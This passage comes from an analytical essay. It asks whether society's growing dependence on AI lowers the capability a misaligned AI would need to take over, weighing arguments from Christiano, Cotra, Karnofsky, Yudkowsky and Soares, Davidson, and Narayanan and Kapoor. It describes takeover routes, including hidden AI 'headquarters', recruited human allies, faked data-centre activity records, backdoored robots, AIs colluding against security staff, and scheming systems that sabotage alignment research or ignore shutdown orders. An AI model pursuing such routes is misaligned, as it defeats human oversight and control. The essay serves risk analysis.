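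The military part of the argument is easy to believe, partly because the same report recommends that states adopt AI weapons and carefully integrate AI into command. It recommends this despite the danger it describes, on the grounds that holding back would be too risky. However, the report compares AI with the power grid, which people also cannot switch off without immense harm, and the grid does not govern anyone. Being harmful to shut down gives a system power only if it has aims of its own or somebody else directs it. The argument explains how a misaligned AI could gain a strong position, but it does not show that an AI would be misaligned.

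In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

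She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, AI-made forgeries have ruined public debate, and household devices have become entry points for hackers. None of these harms would be fatal alone, but an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

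Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the trigger in the scenario, simultaneous blackouts across three continents, would be a catastrophe for a healthy society too. The scenario would show that the accumulated damage made the difference only if the trigger were something an intact society could survive, such as a regional blackout or an ordinary recession.

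She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the chance to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but supply chains and economies recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be irreversible.

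### The shared argument

These authors do not all set out to explain AI takeover, and only Christiano tells the story with influence-seeking AI at its centre. Their arguments can still be combined:

1. People give AI systems access to essential services because it pays to do so, and nobody has to seize access that they already hold. (How much access people will give is an empirical question. That a holder need not seize it is a conceptual point.)
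2. As AI takes over work and decisions, people lose skills, income and positions that they could have used to resist. (Empirical.)
3. People take longer to restore essential services without AI, perhaps longer than they can live without those services. (Empirical.)
4. Switching AI off costs people more, so they are slower to do it and their threats to do it are less believable. (Empirical.)
5. The success of a bid for power depends on the AI's capability and access together, set against people's ability to resist and recover. (Conceptual.)
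6. Other things being equal, AI systems therefore need less capability to take over a dependent society than an intact one. (Conclusion.)

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it holds only "other things being equal." That condition sets aside the help that loyal AI systems might give and the chance that a capable enough system would gain access without people granting it. Critics also expect that the owners of AI would keep control of it, or that people would have time to respond.

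The claims about recovery time and the harm done by a shutdown also overlap, because both depend on fallback capacity, meaning what people can still do, and for how long, when the automated systems are off or hostile. For example, switching off a hospital's AI would do little harm if staff could return to paper records in an afternoon, but would be nearly unthinkable if that took six months. Treating slow recovery and harmful shutdowns as separate reasons for alarm therefore risks counting the same weakness twice. Trained crews and manual controls would help with both problems.

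Writers on AI risk often treat gradual and sudden loss of control as separate risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), for example, lists them separately among six catastrophic risks. If the argument above is right, the kind of gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe also makes a sudden one more likely, and an analyst who estimates the two risks independently will underestimate the danger.

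### From collapse to rule by AI

An AI takeover need not follow a correlated failure, even one that stops essential services and leaves people unable to restore them. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in blackouts, riots and wars, with no one in charge. Christiano's ends in takeover because he assumes that sophisticated influence-seeking systems will still be running after the failure and that people will probably be unable to get rid of them. He regards this as the key difference between his scenario and an ordinary accident or conflict.

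AI systems would keep running only as long as someone or something maintained their power supply. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI risk forecaster Ajeya Cotra defined a "self-sufficient" AI population as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants and robots, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to repair its own electricity supply, mine the quartz for its silicon and manufacture its own chips. AI clearly could not do this when she wrote, but she thought it more likely than not that it could within ten years. An AI that wiped out humanity before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself as well.

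Collapse could therefore be a disaster for the AI too. Suppose people need AI-run logistics to get food, and the AI's data centres need human electricians to keep running for long. A cascading failure that took down the grid would starve the people and shut down the AI. A system that understood this would avoid such a failure and prefer something like Christiano's ignored order, in which the power stations keep running and only the chain of command changes.

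Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could keep firm control of the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. They could manipulate or coerce some people into maintaining their infrastructure. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk magazine, she suggested asking how many people a given population of AIs would need, and whether those people would need expertise or could simply follow the AIs' instructions. An AI that needed a few thousand obedient labourers would be in a much stronger position than one that needed the world's chip engineers.

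Humans might also voluntarily give AI systems more authority in a catastrophe, hoping to use them to deal with it, as Wei Dai suggested in his reply to Ngo. A government facing famine would have good reason to let the best available AI logistics system requisition lorries and fuel. If that system was misaligned, it would have gained powers that no parliament would grant in a normal year. This route from collapse to AI rule seems more believable than a deliberate attack, because it doesn't require the AI to have caused the crisis.

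An AI's self-sufficiency depends on how people have deployed it as well as on what it can do. Cotra points out that an AI clever enough to run power plants might still struggle to survive without people if they had never let it operate the robots that build and maintain the plants. That obstacle would be gone if the economy had already automated its mines, factories and power stations. The numbered argument leaves out this effect of dependence, which would give a hostile AI the means to survive without the people it had overthrown.

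In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes how much output an industry would lose without people from how much it would lose without machines. She writes that removing machines from farming would probably cut yields by well over 90%, while removing people would cut them by 100%. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. So people already depend heavily on farm machinery, but the machinery depends on people completely. A collapse is most likely to end in AI rule when people can no longer manage without machines that can run without human help.

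Cotra's most advanced milestone is the point when humans would only get in the way of producing AI. By then, she writes, every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and it would be "trivial" for AI systems to take over if they wanted to. But AI at that stage would also outperform people at practically every physical task with a measurable result. Her example therefore does not show whether AI would win easily because people had handed over their armies or because it could have beaten those armies anyway.

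## The case that capability alone decides

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a sufficiently capable AI could defeat armies that people still commanded. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. If they are right, it makes little difference whether people have first lost the skills and positions they would need to resist, because people who still had them would lose too.

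### Superintelligence against an intact society

Yudkowsky has long compared a conflict with a superintelligence to a chess game against a much stronger player. A novice can be confident of losing even if he can't say which moves will beat him. Likewise, being unable to describe how a superintelligence would win doesn't show that it would lose. But chess players start with equal pieces, and a grandmaster who gave up enough of them would lose to an ordinary club player. In an intact society, people would hold the power stations, factories and weapons, so the AI would start with very few pieces and would have to acquire the rest before anybody stopped it.

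Some people object that an AI would need a whole civilization of its own before it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer them in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page of the book's online supplement. They doubt that this intuition, drawn from humans, applies to AI, since one AI could be far more capable than any person. They also expect AIs to become numerous quickly. They argue that with computers, the hard part is solving a problem at all, and speed and volume follow soon after. For example, only the most powerful computers could at first recognise speech or draw 3D graphics in real time, but this lasted only a few years. A person takes decades to raise and train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI onto every computer it has. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. They put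 little weight on comparing copies with people, but they infer that AI able to take over with a million copies would soon have a million copies.

They expect the AI to use human infrastructure until it can build something better. It could run on existing computers, take control of industrial machines, use today's robots to build better robot factories, and use existing DNA synthesis laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. In the contest model, access *a* would then rise with capability *c*, whether or not anyone granted the AI that access.

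The argument that capability alone decides assumes that software can already reach the industrial base. An AI can't take control of a lathe with no network connection, or a warehouse where people carry the boxes, without persuading, paying or threatening somebody. Software can reach much of today's industry, so even a society where people still do most of the work is more exposed than it would have been in 1960. Automation therefore matters more to the argument than its conclusion suggests.

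*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review in The Argument, gives the first explicit premise of the book it reviews as the claim that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. That premise is compatible with dependence lowering the takeover threshold, because a much weaker system might take over a dependent society before anyone built a superintelligence. In the contest model with m = 2, AI systems with a capability of 1,000 have a 99% chance of beating the intact society and a 99.99% chance of beating the dependent one, so dependence hardly matters at that level. Dependence makes a large difference only for systems of middling capability, so anyone who thinks capability alone decides must also believe that AI will pass through that range quickly.

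### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems of roughly human ability would be enough. By "defeat" he meant that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He left aside why they would try, and reasoned as follows:

1. Around 2036, a developer trains an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do.
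2. Training it takes far more computing power than running it. Drawing on a report by Cotra, Karnofsky assumes 10^30 calculations for training and 10^14 per second for each running copy.
3. The computing power used in training could therefore run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for some 300 million copies to work for a year each, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.
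4. The copies earn money as engineers, scientists and traders, which pays for more computers, and they find ways to run more copies on each computer. Their population could grow into the billions.
5. If they coordinate against people, humanity faces an opponent with human skills, comparable numbers and perhaps a larger economy.

The third step is sensitive to its inputs. If running each copy took ten times as much computing power, roughly the central estimate in Cotra's report, the same total would support about 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that using all of the report's central estimates would give a larger population than his, but at a later date.

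People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky answers that the AIs would look for an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run computers and factories safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies to buy the property in their own names, or fake their activity records so that a company's data centre seemed to be doing its normal work. Once they had a headquarters, they could use it to make money, develop weapons and sell robots with hidden back doors. It might eventually be dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

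This argument relies partly on the dependence it is supposed to make unnecessary. In Karnofsky's default scenario, people create huge numbers of AIs because doing so is profitable, and the AIs come to take part in high-level company decisions and perhaps to operate robots and military drones. He cites Christiano's *What failure looks like* as a fuller account of this kind of scenario. Wide deployment gives the AIs their numbers and some of their access. It also discourages a shutdown because, as Karnofsky points out, people who switched off every AI they suspected would struggle to get any value from their own servers and robots.

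He also describes a version without wide deployment, which he considers in many ways more dangerous. If people ran only a few human-level AIs, a great deal of computing power would be available to anyone who could rent or hack it. One AI could copy itself onto some servers, recruit a few allies, and grow while looking like an ordinary trading firm. This version relies much less on dependence but requires more of the AI. A dozen skilled criminals can also rent servers and make money, but that has not been enough for them to take over the world. The AI has the advantage that it can copy itself, but it would have to go unnoticed until it had made enough copies, and an AI of only human ability might well fail at that.

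Karnofsky gives another reason to discount slow erosion. Civilization has come through world wars and huge changes in how people live without seeming close to collapse, so he thinks unemployment or misinformation caused by AI would be a real but lesser problem. That record suggests people can absorb a lot of damage, but the people who rebuilt after those wars still knew how to run their own farms, railways and power stations.

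### How much sooner a takeover becomes possible

If AI is going to reach the intact society's threshold anyway, dependence changes only the date. Suppose dependence divides the threshold by *k*, and capability doubles every *T* months. AI then reaches the lower threshold earlier by:

T × log₂(k) months

A tenfold reduction in the capability needed for a takeover equals 3.3 doublings. AI would therefore reach the threshold about 13 months sooner if capability doubles every four months, and about 23 months sooner if it doubles every seven.

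These two doubling times come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the longest tasks the model can complete at least half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's older estimate was that the time horizon doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong. With more recent models, it has doubled roughly every four months.

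Even 13 months overstates the effect if people are not yet dependent on AI when its capability starts to climb. In the following illustration, AI starts with a capability of 1, and the intact society's threshold is 100. The threshold stays at 100 in one case and falls steadily to 10 over ten years in the other.

| Time for capability to double | Threshold reached if society stays intact | Threshold reached if society becomes dependent over ten years |
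|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 27 months | 24 months |
| 7 months | 47 months | 39 months |
| 36 months | 239 months | 120 months |

The effect of human dependence on AI varies with how fast dependence grows compared with capability. If capability doubles every four months, ten years of growing dependence lets AI reach the takeover threshold less than three months sooner, because it crosses the threshold before dependence has grown much. If capability doubles only every three years, dependence cuts the time to reach the threshold from about 20 years to 10.

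### Why task length is a loose stand-in

No one has measured a doubling time for the ability to take over a society, and task length could mislead as a proxy for it in several ways. One is that a 50% success rate may be far too low. An AI with a 50% chance of success at each step of a ten-step plan would complete the plan about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step, it would succeed about one time in nine. An AI that could retry failed steps unnoticed would do better, but some steps, such as corrupting a general, may be hard to retry.

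Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

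Besides, software tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, while a takeover would require a great deal of judgement about people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. Models kept improving quickly on some kinds of task but remained weaker where judgement mattered. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

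The writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's benchmark greatly exaggerates what AI can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures from OpenAI and Google to calculate that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. On METR's chart, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached four hours at the same success rate in early 2026. Part of this gap may arise because METR measured task length by timing generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If the abilities needed for a takeover grow equally slowly, there is more time for human dependence on AI to affect how much capability a takeover requires.

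The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested different ways of handling the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 13-month and 23-month figures depend only on the doubling time.

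There is also evidence that progress is accelerating. METR spent 11 weeks examining work at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and saw no sign of a major bottleneck ahead. If the same speed-up cut a four-month doubling time to about two months, AI would reach a tenfold lower threshold only seven months sooner.

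Outsiders can't fully check METR's explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both may be right if inputs other than training compute mattered more, but AI would then have contributed less to the acceleration.

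### How quickly people are coming to depend on AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same survey that the share among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February to about 41% by October. Earlier figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, so the next figures may not be quite comparable either.

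Large firms adopt AI more often, so counting firms understates how many people work in places that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment.

AI agents can plan and carry out several steps of work by themselves. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from firms with revenue above $1 billion said their firms were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller firms, the share stayed at 22%. Firms most often scaled agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

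At these rates, both the Census figure for all firms and the McKinsey figure for large ones would double in about 21 months, three to five times as long as METR's time horizon takes to double. If the takeover threshold also halved every 21 months, AI in the earlier illustration would reach it sooner than if the threshold stayed fixed, by about four months with a four-month doubling time and about a year with a seven-month one.

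Even that assumption is generous, since a firm that uses AI may not need it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. But executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A Goldman Sachs survey of small firms that had taken part in its business programme found that 86% used AI but 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These findings suggest that most firms could switch AI off tomorrow and carry on, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's side of the timing argument.

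### When dependence would still matter

Capability might stop growing so quickly. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Governments or companies might also slow it deliberately. After AI agents hacked other organisations several times in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

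A pause in capability growth would not stop firms from handing more work to the models they already had. Suppose developers held AI at a capability of 30 while the threshold fell from 100 to 10 over ten years, as in the illustration. The AI would have an even chance of taking over after about five years, without having improved. A pause would therefore protect people for long only if they also preserved their ability to manage without AI.

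National averages may also hide dependence in the places that matter most. The Census survey counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write menus as one firm, the same as a company that operates power stations. Overall adoption has recently followed firms' forecasts closely. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that TechInformed describes. But we can learn little from those forecasts about a sudden change in a few critical organisations.

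AI laboratories already use AI far more than the average firm. Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. These were informal estimates, and people still directed the research. Even so, a misaligned model that did most of a laboratory's work could have access to its successors' training and to the code meant to contain it. Karnofsky suggests a similar risk in cyber defence, where attacking AIs might coordinate with the AIs that security staff were using for help. If armed forces automated quickly too, the capability needed for a takeover could fall within months, while most firms still used AI only for emails.

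Carlsmith hopes that other AIs would restrain a single superintelligence, but he still finds it disturbingly plausible that the first one would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities grew extremely fast. He points out, however, that by then its developer might already have used slightly weaker models to strengthen cybersecurity and test the systems that monitor it, and that rival companies' models would also be improving rapidly. He adds that nobody knows how much advantage superintelligence gives over large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than humans.

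His objection also makes it harder to imagine the intact society that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires, because people may be using other AIs for much of their defence by the time anyone can build a superintelligence. Karnofsky would reply that many competing AIs would not protect people if the AIs sided with one another against them.

Capability alone determines whether an AI takeover succeeds if AI improves much faster than people come to depend on it, can obtain the access it lacks before they stop it, and outmatches any loyal AI they have. Dependence is decisive if AI spends years capable enough to take over a society that depends on it but not one that doesn't, as might happen after a pause or a slowdown. If AI laboratories and armed forces automate within a year or two while capability keeps doubling every few months, capability and dependence would both contribute, and it might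 be impossible to tell afterwards which had made the difference.

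## The case that dependence does not make takeover easier

Sceptics of the dependence argument accept that people will hand a great deal of work to AI. Some doubt that any AI would use this against people, because its developers will have made it obedient or because it could get what it wants peacefully. Others say that the capability needed for a takeover would stay roughly the same, since people would keep the property, positions of authority and safeguards that matter. A few allow that dependence could lower this threshold for a time, but expect people to notice and raise it again. Only the claim that the threshold would stay the same directly contradicts the argument built on Christiano's scenario. Making AI obedient, for example, would make a takeover unlikely, but it would not raise the capability that a disobedient AI would need.

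### Whether any AI would exploit dependence

Several critics of *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argued online that the problem would largely disappear if each AI system reliably did what its own operator wanted. They added that this reliability would have to be cheap, since firms might otherwise prefer a less obedient system that cost less. Owners could then ask their AI whether a planned change would leave them powerless, and reject the change if so. People who understand little about finance or politics would have an AI looking after their interests as skilfully as anyone else's. Such a society could depend completely on AI without having a hostile party to fear.

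One of the paper's authors replied that AI is mostly developed and deployed by companies and governments rather than individuals, and that their leaders often serve the organisation more than they direct it. An AI that faithfully served a ministry might help it grow at the expense of the minister and everyone else. This is a reasonable defence of the gradual disempowerment thesis. For a takeover by misaligned AI, a simpler reply is that we can't learn how capable hostile systems would have to be by considering a world without any.

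The critics also do not treat obedience as certain. One of them guessed at a 20% chance that AI able to replace human workers would be scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. In the contest model, AI systems with a capability of 30 had an 8% chance of taking over the intact society and a 90% chance of taking over the dependent one. If these systems had a 20% chance of being misaligned, and always attempted takeover when they were, the overall risk would be under 2% in the intact society and 18% in the dependent one. Developers would have to cut the chance of misalignment from 20% to about 2% to offset the effect of dependence. Better alignment reduces the risk by the same proportion in both societies, so it is a good reason to worry less about takeover, but it does not show that dependence is harmless.

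An AI with aims of its own might still leave people alone. In a discussion of Carlsmith's framework, one critic argued that the usual case for expecting a violent takeover would also predict that people try to disempower each other by force, since almost no two people fully share their values. Most people have not tried this. They trade and compromise, because they would usually lose more by fighting than they would gain. An AI could likewise grow rich within the law and buy what it wanted. The critic added that takeover can become easier while its advantage over compromise shrinks. For instance, an AI that already managed half the world's factories under contract might gain little by seizing them.

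Dependence strengthens this argument by giving AI a more valuable peaceful role. In the contest model, however, that role had to be worth almost as much as victory to offset the lower capability threshold. The AI also has to believe the bargain will last. If it expects people to confiscate its earnings, or to retrain it as soon as a better model comes along, it has less to lose by fighting.

Several sceptics rely on people limiting what AI can earn or own. Davidson answers the worry that AI might come to own the economy by noting that governments could tax its income at more than 50%. Other critics assume that no powerful country will give AI strong property rights until it is fairly sure that the AI is aligned. These measures would keep people rich, but they would also make peace worth less to a misaligned AI. When AI in the model's dependent society valued its peaceful option at 60 and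 failure at 0, it needed a capability of about 12 before a takeover attempt was worthwhile. If a tax halved the value of the peaceful option, the AI would need a capability of only between 6 and 7. So a sceptic who expects AI to be heavily taxed and also content with lawful gains has to explain how both can be true.

Another participant in the discussion thought that the peaceful option might be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because its values and ours might hardly overlap. People who offered the AI incentives to behave well would then get plans that looked harmless but gave it an advantage.

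Lawful conduct might also lead to takeover. Someone else in the same discussion imagined AI systems that lobby for lax pollution rules and then cover the ocean floor with factories, until the heat boils the seas. The example is deliberately extreme, but the critic who had argued for trade conceded that the argument did not cover a peaceful takeover in which people hand over control voluntarily. Without breaking any law, an AI could reach a position from which nobody can remove it, and people would discover this only when they tried. Dependence makes it easier for an AI to reach that position with people's consent.

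### Whether people would really lose their power

Davidson argues that people would still own the economy even if no human earned wages, though most people might own very little. If AI earns no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI does earn wages, developers can quickly build more computers to run more of it, and competition may push its pay down to the cost of keeping it running. Governments could tax any wages above that cost and give the money to people.

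Davidson expects these owners to keep their influence over culture too, because AI would be producing films, news and companionship for human customers. He thinks some customers would let AI exploit their weaknesses, but others would see them do badly and copy the people who were flourishing. He does not think this argument is conclusive.

Davidson's case is strongest for the people at the top. He imagines a few dozen leaders of the dominant states and AI companies, each with a truthful superintelligent adviser. A group that small ought to be able to stop a race that was about to take power from all of them, especially since they would deal with each other repeatedly and could punish anyone who cheated. Davidson can imagine scenarios where every human loses power even though developers have solved alignment, but he guesses that they are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration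 of power in human hands or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

But owning something gives a person control only if other people, or machines, act on that ownership. A shareholder controls a factory because its manager obeys the board, and because a court will send officers if the manager refuses. In the dependent society, AI runs the factory, keeps the share register and does most of the work of the court and the police. A misaligned system could keep paying dividends for years and ignore only the instruction to shut itself down. Davidson allows for this by making an exception for sabotage by misaligned AI. His truthful advisers have the same limitation, because a president who suspects the AI systems running the country has to ask an AI whether the suspicion is justified, and that AI may be a copy of one under suspicion.

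Leaders also have to want the advice. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* noted that Hugo Chávez could have consulted any of the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and most would have warned him against them. He either didn't ask or didn't listen. If only a few dozen people hold real power, they may agree more easily, but a hostile AI also has fewer people to deceive, bribe or isolate.

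Some sceptics base their case less on property than on AI's physical needs. As long as AI relies on people to keep its power stations running, make its chips and repair its machines, the dependence is mutual. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, includes physical and energy constraints among the hard limits that will almost certainly apply to future systems. If those limits leave AI in need of human workers, the workers can refuse to work. An AI that runs more of the economy also needs more electricity and chips, so automation may for a time increase the number of people it needs. In the model, human resistance would then fall by less than the loss of other jobs suggests.

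But, as Cotra suggests, an AI that needs workers does not have to obey them. Landowners depended on peasants for centuries and still ruled them, because any peasant who refused to work risked going hungry while the others might keep working. The outcome of a general strike would depend on which side could hold out longer. Suppose a city had five days' food without AI-run deliveries, and the data centres had six months' spare parts. The city would probably give in first, unless its workers could cut off the electricity straight away. Workers would also lose their leverage once robots could do the repairs.

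### Whether societies protect what they rely on

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a more general reason to expect that people will stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people learned to manage them. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, points out that by "normal" they did not mean boring or unimportant.

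Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They have much less confidence in alignment. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will acquire power whatever people do, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. In terms of the contest model, Narayanan and Kapoor expect access to stay low even when capability is high.

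They base this partly on how organisations adopt technology. Before anyone lets a system make important decisions, it has to handle less important ones reliably. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone thought of putting it in charge of a factory.

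Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of software to predict what people will do or what will happen to them, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was no help in predicting it. Such failures give hospitals reason to be cautious, although they had adopted this tool before its failure became known.

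Engineers can limit the damage from systems that do get through. They can give each system only the permissions its task requires (least privilege) and design its actions so that people can reverse them. They can also install circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers for stock markets after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to help as well. In self-driving cars, Waymo, which had the best safety record, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

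Measures like these could raise the dependent society's threshold considerably. If least privilege held access to 2 instead of 4, and trained crews and good defences kept resistance at 100, the threshold would be 50. That is half the threshold in the intact society, but five times what it would be without the precautions.

The argument is strongest for systems whose failures are easy to see. Christiano's influence-seeking AI would pass every early test, so a long record of reliability would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to look for signs of deceit. These are real advantages, but nobody knows whether they will be enough against a system much more capable than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not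 be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that is wrong, a system might persuade people to let it past the safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that requiring a person to approve every AI decision tends to fail, because either the person starts approving decisions without scrutiny or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits and monitoring that involve a person only when something looks wrong. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all big decisions about running a company. Executives who do that will probably also ask AI which permissions to grant it and when to investigate it.

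Their own comparison of self-driving cars with social media suggests another weakness. When a car hits someone, responsibility is clear, so the manufacturer suffers and regulators act. The harm done by a recommendation algorithm is much harder to trace, and regulators have been slow to respond. Loss of skill seems closer to the social media case, because if hospital staff forget how to run the wards without software, no accident will reveal the problem until the software stops.

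The essay leaves out military AI on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment. This is a large omission for anyone using the essay to answer the dependence argument, because Hendrycks and colleagues find that the pressure to automate is hardest to resist in the armed forces, and control of weapons would matter a great deal in a takeover.

A more basic disagreement is whether AI belongs with electricity and the internet at all. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong by oliviahelens, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The reply grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The objection is a good one. Factories took decades to reorganise around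 electric motors, but there was no risk of the motors deceiving the engineers, as there may be with AI.

Hardening is also partly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor call for resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage from unforeseen shocks, and want control over AI spread among many people and organisations. They warn that an AI agent in charge of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have been clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse risks, which would presumably include a slow loss of skills. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, sums up preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." However, the original essay also mentions the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics.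 If society neglects a danger this familiar, it may also prepare poorly for one it has never faced.

### Whether people would respond in time

Davidson thinks the slowness of gradual disempowerment is a reason to worry about it less today. He expects people to understand the problem better as it develops and to have powerful AI to help them solve it. If everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong incentive to stop it. He contrasts this with a takeover by AI or a coup by people using AI, where the danger may become obvious only when it is too late to respond.

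That contrast limits what the argument can show about takeover. People may have many years to reduce their dependence but very little time once a takeover attempt begins. They would therefore have to act beforehand, while the systems were working well and manual backups looked like a waste of money.

Davidson also doubts that AI could stay mildly misaligned for long. Developers would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people. If these systems were already reasonably well aligned, each generation would align the next one better. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the research while pretending to help. Davidson considers the first outcome a reason for optimism and the second a return to the familiar threat of power-seeking AI. But in the second case, people would meanwhile have handed their power stations and armies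 to systems that were hiding their aims, as Christiano warned.

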